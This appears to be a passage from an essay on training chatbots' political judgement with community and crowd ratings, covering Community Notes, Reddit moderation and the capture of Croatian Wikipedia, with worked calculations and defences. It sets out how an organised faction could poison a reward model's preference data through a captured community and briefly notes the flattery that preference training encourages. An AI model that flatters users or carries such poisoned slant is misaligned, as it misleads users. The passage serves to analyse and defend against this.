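Two studies from 2021 tested how well ordinary people judge accuracy. In *Scaling Up Fact-Checking Using the Wisdom of Crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues asked 1,128 Americans from an online work platform to rate the accuracy of articles from a set of 207 that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. The raters saw only each article's headline and opening sentence, while three professional fact-checkers researched each article in full. The average rating of a small group with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans matched the professionals' average about as closely as the professionals matched one another.

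That comparison slightly favors the crowd, because the average of three professionals' ratings contains less noise than one professional's rating. A fourth professional would probably have matched the average better than the crowd did. The result is still impressive for people who spent so little time on each article, and it suggests that a developer can hire a politically balanced group of raters instead of finding a community that is already balanced.

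Godel, Sanderson and colleagues reported less encouraging results in *Moderating with the Mob*. They had ordinary people and professionals evaluate 135 popular news stories within 72 hours of publication, when fewer published fact-checks were available, and collected 12,883 evaluations. Neither simple averages of the crowd's ratings nor machine-learning models built on them performed as well as the professionals. Both methods worked best when they used only ratings from people who knew a lot about politics. Allen, Arechar and colleagues also found that politically knowledgeable people agreed more with fact-checkers.

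The two studies used different articles, timing and measures of success, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that a balanced crowd is a cheap and reasonable judge of familiar claims but a weaker judge of breaking news. Selecting raters for political knowledge improves accuracy but makes the panel less like the public, as does drawing raters from a forum's members. Neither study examined whether an answer about abortion or immigration was fair, and there is no professional verdict on fairness to compare raters' judgments with.

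### Which job could community judgements do?

How much it matters whom raters represent depends on what the developer wants them for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three purposes. Under "extension", raters apply the designers' own standards to cases the designers have no time to judge. Under "evidence", raters help the designers learn something, such as whether a claim is true or what a community finds offensive. Under "authority", raters have some right to settle how the model behaves because they represent the people it affects.

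Each purpose calls for different people. OpenAI's early work on instruction-following was mostly extension, and the company tended to reject applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75 per cent of the time. That makes sense if the goal is to copy the researchers' judgments, but not if the raters are meant to have the authority to reach their own. Evidence about facts calls for people with relevant knowledge, while evidence about public attitudes calls for a representative sample.

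Community records are poorly suited to extending a developer's own judgment, because the members have never seen the developer's guidelines. A developer can come close by choosing a forum whose rules it already likes, but then it sets the standards through that choice and the members only apply them.

The natural use of community judgments is as evidence. Community Notes ratings are evidence of whether a correction is sound, and removals from a forum are evidence of what its members will not tolerate. Developers have to be careful about what each judgment is evidence of. Reddit votes, for example, are excellent evidence of what Reddit's voters like but weak evidence of what the public considers fair.

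Coyne argues that raters can acquire authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the public and the developer accepts their right to decide. Most online communities can't meet the first condition because people who join a forum select themselves, and on Reddit whoever creates a subreddit becomes its first moderator. The same objection applies to ordinary crowd raters, since nobody chose them to represent anyone.

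This problem is serious here because Coyne treats political controversy as a matter of authority. His example is whether a model should say who won the 2020 American presidential election or refuse to answer. He accepts that the question has a correct answer, but thinks a refusal raises questions of democratic legitimacy that the public should help to decide. He seems right that the public should have a say in whether a chatbot discusses a subject at all. But if the public wants an answer, who won is a matter of evidence rather than a panel's vote.

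More broadly, Coyne advises splitting a judgement into parts and collecting each part in the way that suits it. For an answer about immigration, people who know the research could check the figures, and a representative panel could judge whether the answer treats each side fairly. The developer could decide on the tone itself.

Splitting the work would also expose some confusion in existing systems. An early Community Notes rule dropped raters who often disagreed with the system's provisional verdicts. That is defensible if ratings are evidence and those raters are careless, but much harder to defend if X claims that its users decide, because the rule removes people for disagreeing. Coyne calls this kind of mismatch misattribution and warns that it can let a company appear to hand over responsibility it has kept. A company may say "the community decided" after it has chosen the community,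 set the threshold and discarded inconvenient ratings itself.

### Skill without a mandate

Experienced members arguably judge political discussion better than crowd raters do. A regular on Change My View has read hundreds of arguments about gun control and can recognise a stale one. Members see the whole conversation and have to live with the results if they reward bad behaviour. Other people correct their judgements through appeals, meta-moderation or complaints. A crowd rater may spend two minutes on an answer and never find out whether the judgement was good.

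The evidence for this skill is mostly indirect. It includes Godel, Sanderson and colleagues' finding about political knowledge, and evidence that crowd raters tend to find arguments more persuasive when they agree with them. But long experience on a forum may also lead members to share its blind spots. Some of the skill can also be taught, since crowd raters who were told the New York Times's criteria broadly agreed with its editors. Members have practised judging other people's arguments, but a chatbot is supposed to inform users who may not want an argument.

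Even if community members' skill were beyond doubt, it would not entitle them to speak for others. A doctor's knowledge is a reason to believe a diagnosis, but it does not give the doctor a right to decide how much a country should spend on hospitals. Similarly, an experienced moderator may be the best judge of whether a comment misrepresents an opponent, but has no special right to decide whether a chatbot should treat the morality of abortion as an open question. The chatbot's users will include people who have never heard of the forum and have had no chance to vote the moderator out.

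One way to avoid the problem is to drop the single standard. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that averaging people's preferences produces a model for a user who does not exist. Gârbacea would let models adapt to each person within common safety limits. This works well for length, vocabulary and technical detail, but on political topics it risks the flattery that ordinary preference training already encourages. Gârbacea herself lists filter bubbles among the dangers. A user may reasonably choose a shorter account of the abortion debate, but an account that omits the side they disagree with is not fair.

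### Letting a panel check a community's norms

Coyne mentions the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries, whose verdicts deserve respect partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because their members are chosen at random. Jurors also hear from witnesses who know more than they do. A developer could similarly have a community supply the experience and a recruited panel decide what to adopt.

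A developer could start by showing a community's rules to a randomly recruited panel with equal numbers from each political side, and keep only the rules that most people on both sides approve. For example, a debating forum might require members to describe an opposing view in terms its supporters would accept. A language model could then apply the approved rules as written principles. Anthropic has tried a related method, Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public helped write the principles.

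Approval of a rule in the abstract proves little, because almost everyone supports fairness in principle but not always in particular cases. The panel should therefore also see examples in matching pairs, such as an answer that describes opponents of abortion badly and one that describes its supporters equally badly. If each side objects only to the answer that describes it badly, the rule is too vague to use. A rule that requires reputable sources could also fail if both sides like the wording but cannot agree on which sources are reputable.

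A panel can also check how a community applies its rules. A developer with 10,000 preference pairs from a forum could draw 500 at random and have ten people from each side judge every one. Those 10,000 judgements would cost between $14,000 and $45,000 in wages at the rates and speed assumed earlier. Suppose the left-leaning majority agreed with the forum on 90 per cent of the pairs and the right-leaning majority on 70 per cent. The margins of error would be about 3 and 4 percentage points, so the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The developer could then look for the kinds of pair that caused it and remove them, or ask the panel to judge more of them.

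Some disagreements between the panel and community members would come from the panel's inexperience. For example, crowd raters preferred GPT-4's extensive rewrites to Wikipedia editors' small changes, and an editor could explain why a small change is often safer. The panel should hear such reasons before its final vote. If the two groups still disagree about a fact, the developer should check the evidence. If they disagree about what is fair to each side, the panel's view should carry more weight, because the panel at least resembles the people who will use the chatbot. Recruiting new panellists for each round would also make the panel much harder for an organised group to infiltrate than a forum that anyone can join.

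## Capture and manipulation of the communities

Capture means control of a community's judgements by a faction, its moderators, its owner or an organised group. An online community keeps many of the same members for years, unlike a newly recruited panel, so people who want to change its verdicts have time to influence it. Capture differs from a selection effect in that it is usually deliberate, and the people responsible may adapt to attempts to correct for it.

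### The takeover of Croatian Wikipedia

A small group of administrators controlled the Croatian-language Wikipedia from at least 2011 until 2020. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) describes how the group introduced far-right bias and disinformation, and reverted, banned or blocked editors who objected. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, published a review of the case in June 2021. According to Smallbones (2021), in *Croatian Wikipedia*, an outside expert wrote the review anonymously, presumably to avoid harassment. The review concluded that the group apparently consisted of "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies", The Record reports in *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*.

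One of the distorted articles was about Jasenovac, a camp run by Croatia's fascist Ustase regime during the Second World War. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. Between 2017 and 2020, the Croatian edition called it a collection and labour camp. It also gave equal weight to historians' estimates of the number of victims and the much lower figures from people who deny the crimes. Such false balance is especially harmful in training data because it looks like neutrality. A reward model trained on edits to the article could learn that a fair account gives scholars and deniers equal weight.

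The same edition could describe other groups' crimes plainly. Kharazian and colleagues cite a 2013 comparison of articles on Srebrenica, where the Bosnian Serb army massacred Bosniaks in 1995. The Croatian article called the killings genocide, while an early Serbian version played them down. Someone who checked only that subject might have concluded that the Croatian edition was more reliable than the Serbian one. A developer who wants to detect capture therefore has to check the subjects on which a faction has something to hide.

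To find out why the Serbian edition largely escaped capture, Kharazian and colleagues interviewed members of both communities and people with roles across Wikipedia. They propose that the Croatian edition was captured because it was a valuable target, it was slow to open its administration to newcomers, and its members preferred informal, personal authority to formal rules. Size alone cannot explain the outcome. Since 2016, the Croatian edition has averaged 181 active editors a month and the Serbian edition 318, but the Bosnian edition, which has averaged only 44, did not suffer a complete takeover. Their explanation is plausible, though a comparison of two communities cannot show how much each condition mattered.

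Volunteers did most of the work of ending the takeover. By 2020 they had got many of the administrators removed, and in November of that year the community banned the group's leader from every edition of Wikipedia. Smallbones quotes a participant who said the leader had an "army" of false accounts. The volunteers found their evidence in the public page histories, but a developer who used the edition at any time in the preceding nine years would have trained on captured data.

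### Moderators who treat one side more strictly

Moderators can bias a record without planning to take over a community. In *Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation* (2024), Justin Huang, Jangwon Choi and Yuqin Wan found that volunteer moderators on Reddit were more likely to remove comments whose politics opposed their own. A small number of people may be responsible for such a pattern. Kharazian and colleagues cite research showing that most projects like Wikipedia become oligarchies over time, as early leaders consolidate their power, and that the software of most online communities encourages this by giving a few users special privileges.

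Unequal removal rates are not always a sign of bias. People may be ruder in a forum where most members disagree with them, so moderators who apply the rules evenly would remove more of their comments. Equal rates can also hide bias if moderators are harder on the side that behaves better.

A fairer test would compare comments that are equally rude. Suppose a politically balanced panel judges 100 left-leaning and 100 right-leaning comments equally uncivil, and moderators had removed 60 of the left-leaning ones and 30 of the right-leaning ones. Chance would very rarely produce so large a gap. A developer could then give removals from that forum less weight, or use only comments the panel agreed should be removed. The panel would need to see removed comments too, so the developer would have to save copies before Reddit blanked them.

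### Organised rating

A group without moderators' powers can influence a record by rating together. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five X accounts that worked to remove notes from Conservative politicians' tweets during the 2024 British election. They voted against 97 per cent of the corrective notes on the tweets they were protecting. Notes disappeared at a higher rate than usual from 84 tweets by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and others connected with the party.

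Indicator could not establish who was behind the accounts, and neither the Conservative Party nor X answered its questions. Some of the group's objections were sound, and some of its attempts failed. Many notes on political posts lose helpful status without any campaign against them, so the evidence for an effect is the unusual rate of loss, which doesn't identify the notes that would have survived. Five accounts still plausibly made a difference, because the median note has about 37 ratings and five accounts acting together can make up more than a tenth of a note's raters.

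Other campaigns have been public. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* reports that an account called Shadow of Ezra asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote down a note on one of its posts. The note had reached helpful status in about three hours and lost it after about a day. The order of events suggests that the appeal worked but doesn't prove it. The Tow Center, a journalism research group, found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another.

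Accusations of organised rating come from the right as well as the left. The Federalist's *Block Community Notes We Don't Like* (2024) alleged that Kamala Harris's presidential campaign wanted volunteers to block notes it disliked, citing a user of the campaign's chat server. The Federalist is a conservative outlet that opposed Harris, and a chat remark is weaker evidence than a record of how each user rated the notes.

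These campaigns affect training data even after the election. A note that loses helpful status drops out of a dataset of successful notes. If the developer treats undecided notes as failures, the note may even become the rejected answer in a preference pair, which would train the reward model to score an accurate correction below a worse one.

### How many bad-faith raters would it take?

Truong and colleagues also used their simulation of Community Notes to test the effect of dishonest raters. Even when all raters were honest and ratings were realistically sparse, the algorithm left more than 40 per cent of deserving notes unpublished, although they put the figure at 30 to 40 per cent in the mildest case. The share rose above 80 per cent when honest raters differed greatly in leniency.

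They then made some of the raters dishonestly try to suppress notes that deserved to be published. When about 12 per cent of raters did this consistently, even without coordination, the algorithm published none of the deserving notes. When the dishonest raters opposed only one side's notes, about 20 per cent of all raters had to be dishonest to suppress all of that side's deserving notes, and the other side's notes appeared as before. As few as 5 per cent could suppress nine tenths of the targeted notes if the community was polarised and members were choosy about which side's notes they rated. The algorithm's filter for raters who often disagree with its verdicts failed once there were enough dishonest raters to change the verdicts.

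Suppressing one side's notes harms training more than random errors do. Random errors make it harder for a reward model to learn anything, but one-sided suppression gives it a consistent pattern to learn. The model could learn to rate corrections of one party as unhelpful, which is probably what the dishonest raters wanted.

The percentages probably overstate the risk to X as a whole. The simulated raters always knew which notes deserved publication, and 5 per cent of the 1.15 million raters in X's data would be about 58,000 people. Truong and colleagues describe testing only the scoring model and the one filter. The simulation appears to have left out several further safeguards that Selvam and colleagues list in X's live system. That system looks for cliques of accounts that rate the same notes, predicts which verdicts are likely to flip, and waits for more ratings before it confirms that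 a note is helpful. The British case suggests that a small group could still influence particular notes in 2024, though X may have improved its defences since.

In July 2026, Selvam and colleagues reported that coordinated users could sometimes fake agreement across viewpoints, and that X had added safeguards against this.

### When the owner takes part

A platform's owner can manipulate a community without infiltrating it, because the owner controls the software and the rules. In February 2025, Indicator (2025) reported Elon Musk's complaint that Community Notes were "being gamed". An owner who believes this can change how the system counts ratings. Outsiders would then have to work out from X's published code and data whether the change had fixed the system or biased it.

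In October 2026, it emerged that X was also writing most of the notes it displayed. *X handed fact-checking to the crowd. Then it became the crowd* (DiResta, 2026) reported that six accounts run by the company had produced more than 90 per cent of AI-written notes in September and 55 per cent of all notes with helpful status. People who followed the system closely had not realised this. Indicator's earlier article, *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*, for example, had said that power was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers".

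Miller and colleagues had set out X's position two weeks before DiResta's report, writing that "users, not the platform or an AI, control which notes show on X". They added that the Community Writer uses the same public interface as everyone else's AI writers and earns its submission quota in the same way. DiResta agrees that notes still need the approval of a diverse set of human raters, and accepts that X's notes may succeed because they are better. But she calculates that only about 9 per cent of them reach helpful status once deleted notes are counted, a rate similar to that of other leading AI writers and lower than that of some of the most prolific human writers. She attributes X's dominance partly to scale and access, since outsiders must pay for Grok and for data that X's engineers can use for free. DiResta has some stake in the question because she runs her own AI writer, which she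 describes in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026).

X's answer covers who approves notes but not who decides which notes people can rate. In June 2026, 42 per cent of the posts with a helpful note had notes only from AI writers. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw no need to propose an alternative. They may be right, but the raters on those posts could only accept an AI's wording or leave the post without a note.

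Whoever writes most of the notes can also influence which claims receive them. Suppose two parties each make 1,000 false claims. An AI writer submits accurate notes on 300 of one party's claims and 100 of the other's, and raters on both sides approve them all. Every note is fair, but a model's training data drawn from these notes would contain three times as many corrections of the first party. Bridging would not reveal the imbalance, because raters judge one note at a time. Nobody has shown that X's writer selects posts this way, and X has published the writer's code, which makes it easier to check.

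DiResta also reports that Musk helped spread the false rumour about ballot counts in Los Angeles, on which none of the proposed notes reached helpful status. Notes on such partisan subjects often fail to win agreement, so their failure here is not evidence that Musk interfered. But a developer might still hesitate to rely on a record whose owner takes sides in the disputes it covers.

### Why training raises the stakes

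Someone who captures a forum gains influence over its readers. If a developer trains a chatbot on the forum's judgements, that person also gains some influence over everyone who uses the chatbot, most of whom will never have visited the forum. Kharazian and colleagues found that being a valuable target helped to make Croatian Wikipedia vulnerable. Training a chatbot on a community's judgements makes the community a more valuable target without strengthening its defences, which volunteers designed to protect a discussion or an encyclopedia.

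A captured source can have a large effect even if it supplies only a small part of the data. Suppose five communities each provide a fifth of a developer's preference pairs on immigration, and each pair contains a fair answer and a slanted one. In each community, members prefer the fair answer in 70 per cent of pairs. If a faction then captures one community and makes it always prefer the slanted answer, the fair answer wins only 56 per cent of all pairs. The gap between the two answers' scores under the Bradley-Terry formula falls from 0.85 to 0.24.

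How much this changes the chatbot depends on β, the strength of the training. With β = 5, a model that starts out equally likely to write either answer will write the slanted one about 1 per cent of the time after training on the honest data, and 23 per cent of the time after training on the partly captured data.

The influence would also be harder to notice in a chatbot. Croatian historians warned the public that they did not consider the Croatian Wikipedia reliable, and readers could look up who had changed an article and who had objected, whereas a chatbot's user sees only the answer. The developer may not know where a political lean came from either, because one from a captured forum looks much like one from the base model or the company's own policy.

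None of the groups described above is known to have tried to influence a language model, so the extra incentive to capture communities used as training data is a prediction. That incentive would be weaker if factions did not know which communities a developer used. But if the developer kept its sources secret, members, journalists and researchers would not know to warn it when one of those communities had been captured or manipulated.

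### Are crowd raters harder to capture?

Outsiders would find it harder to capture a group of crowd raters than a forum. The developer chooses the raters, can test them with questions whose answers it already knows, and can replace anyone who seems careless or dishonest. It decides which answers each person rates, so a group of activists could not concentrate on the subjects they cared about. A forum can ban individual members, but it cannot easily replace its whole membership. The main weakness of crowd ratings is that a few people may supply many of them, as in Anthropic's 2022 dataset, and one dishonest rater among those few would have more influence than most members of a large forum.

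All of these raters also follow one employer's instructions. Suppose a company tells its raters to mark down any answer that discusses the costs of immigration, perhaps because it fears bad publicity. Left-wing and right-wing raters will both comply if they want to keep the work. A bridging algorithm would then find agreement across viewpoints, but the agreement would come from the instructions. Recruiting a more representative panel would not help, because the new raters would receive the same instructions. A government that wanted to influence a chatbot would also find it easier to pressure one company than thousands of volunteers.

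Outsiders would also have trouble discovering the problem, because companies seldom publish their instructions to raters. Wikipedia's page histories and X's ratings, by contrast, are public, so volunteers and journalists could find evidence of manipulation in them.

Records from an independent community give some protection against the developer's own bias, while crowd ratings from a recruited panel give some protection against organised outsiders. A community's record is much less independent when the developer also owns the community, as with Grok and Community Notes.

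### Defences

A developer can start by looking at how a community governs itself. Kharazian and colleagues' findings suggest that communities are safer sources when they admit newcomers to positions of power and follow formal rules. The end of the Croatian takeover also shows that an outside authority is valuable, since the local administrators had been blocking the people who complained about them. A forum whose founder appoints all the moderators and hears all the appeals is a riskier source, even if its discussions are good now.

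Using several communities helps most if the developer keeps their judgements separate. In the immigration example, pooling the data allowed one captured forum out of five to remove most of the fair answer's lead. If the developer instead trained a reward model for each community and used the median of the five score gaps, that median would stay at 0.85 until a faction had captured three of the five. If each community had a 10 per cent chance of being captured, independently of the others, the chance of three or more being captured would be less than 1 per cent.

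Real communities are not so independent. Five subreddits have the same owner and may share moderators, and one campaign can send its supporters to all of them. Using a median also excludes the views of honest minorities. If four secular forums and one religious forum disagree about how to discuss abortion, the median will match the secular forums' norms even though nobody has captured any of the five. A developer should therefore investigate a community that suddenly departs from the others, but should not assume that one that has always differed is corrupt.

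Waiting before using new judgements gives people time to expose a campaign, but the wait might have to be long. Indicator's article cites a simulation that used data from June 2025, so it appeared about a year or more after the election it describes. Even a delay of several years would not have kept out Croatian Wikipedia's distortions, which lasted for most of a decade. Delay also makes political data stale, and a campaign may make the final verdict worse than an early one. The note on Shadow of Ezra's post had helpful status for most of its first day. A developer should therefore keep the earlier verdicts and look for sudden changes, instead of saving only the last result.

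Truong and colleagues suggest another warning sign, a sharp fall in the number of published notes from one side. In their simulation, the share of targeted notes that the algorithm published fell from about 20 per cent to about 1 per cent. Manipulation also makes the algorithm's estimates of slant less accurate, so it is hard to know which side a note belongs to. They recommend an outside check, and a recruited panel could provide one by judging the slant of a sample of notes without seeing their ratings. The simulation also suggests that communities are harder to manipulate when members rate notes from both sides without preference. Assigning notes to raters at random should therefore make organised rating harder, as well as helping with missing ratings.

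Panels can audit a community's judgements, but a simple random sample may miss a narrow capture. Suppose a faction cares only about wartime history, which accounts for 2 per cent of the community's preference pairs. A sample of 500 pairs would contain about ten on that subject. Even if the faction had reversed all of them, the panel's overall agreement with the community would fall by at most two percentage points, within the margin of error. The developer should instead draw a large sample from each sensitive subject and repeat the audit regularly with new panellists. Questions of fact need specialists too, since a panel of ordinary people may not know how many died at Jasenovac. Comparing articles in several languages is an easy way to find passages that a historian should check.

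If an audit finds a captured source, the developer needs to know which judgements came from it and when. Recording the community and date of every preference pair lets the developer remove the affected pairs. Removing them does not change a model already trained on them, so the developer would also have to retrain the reward model and repeat the reinforcement learning that used it.
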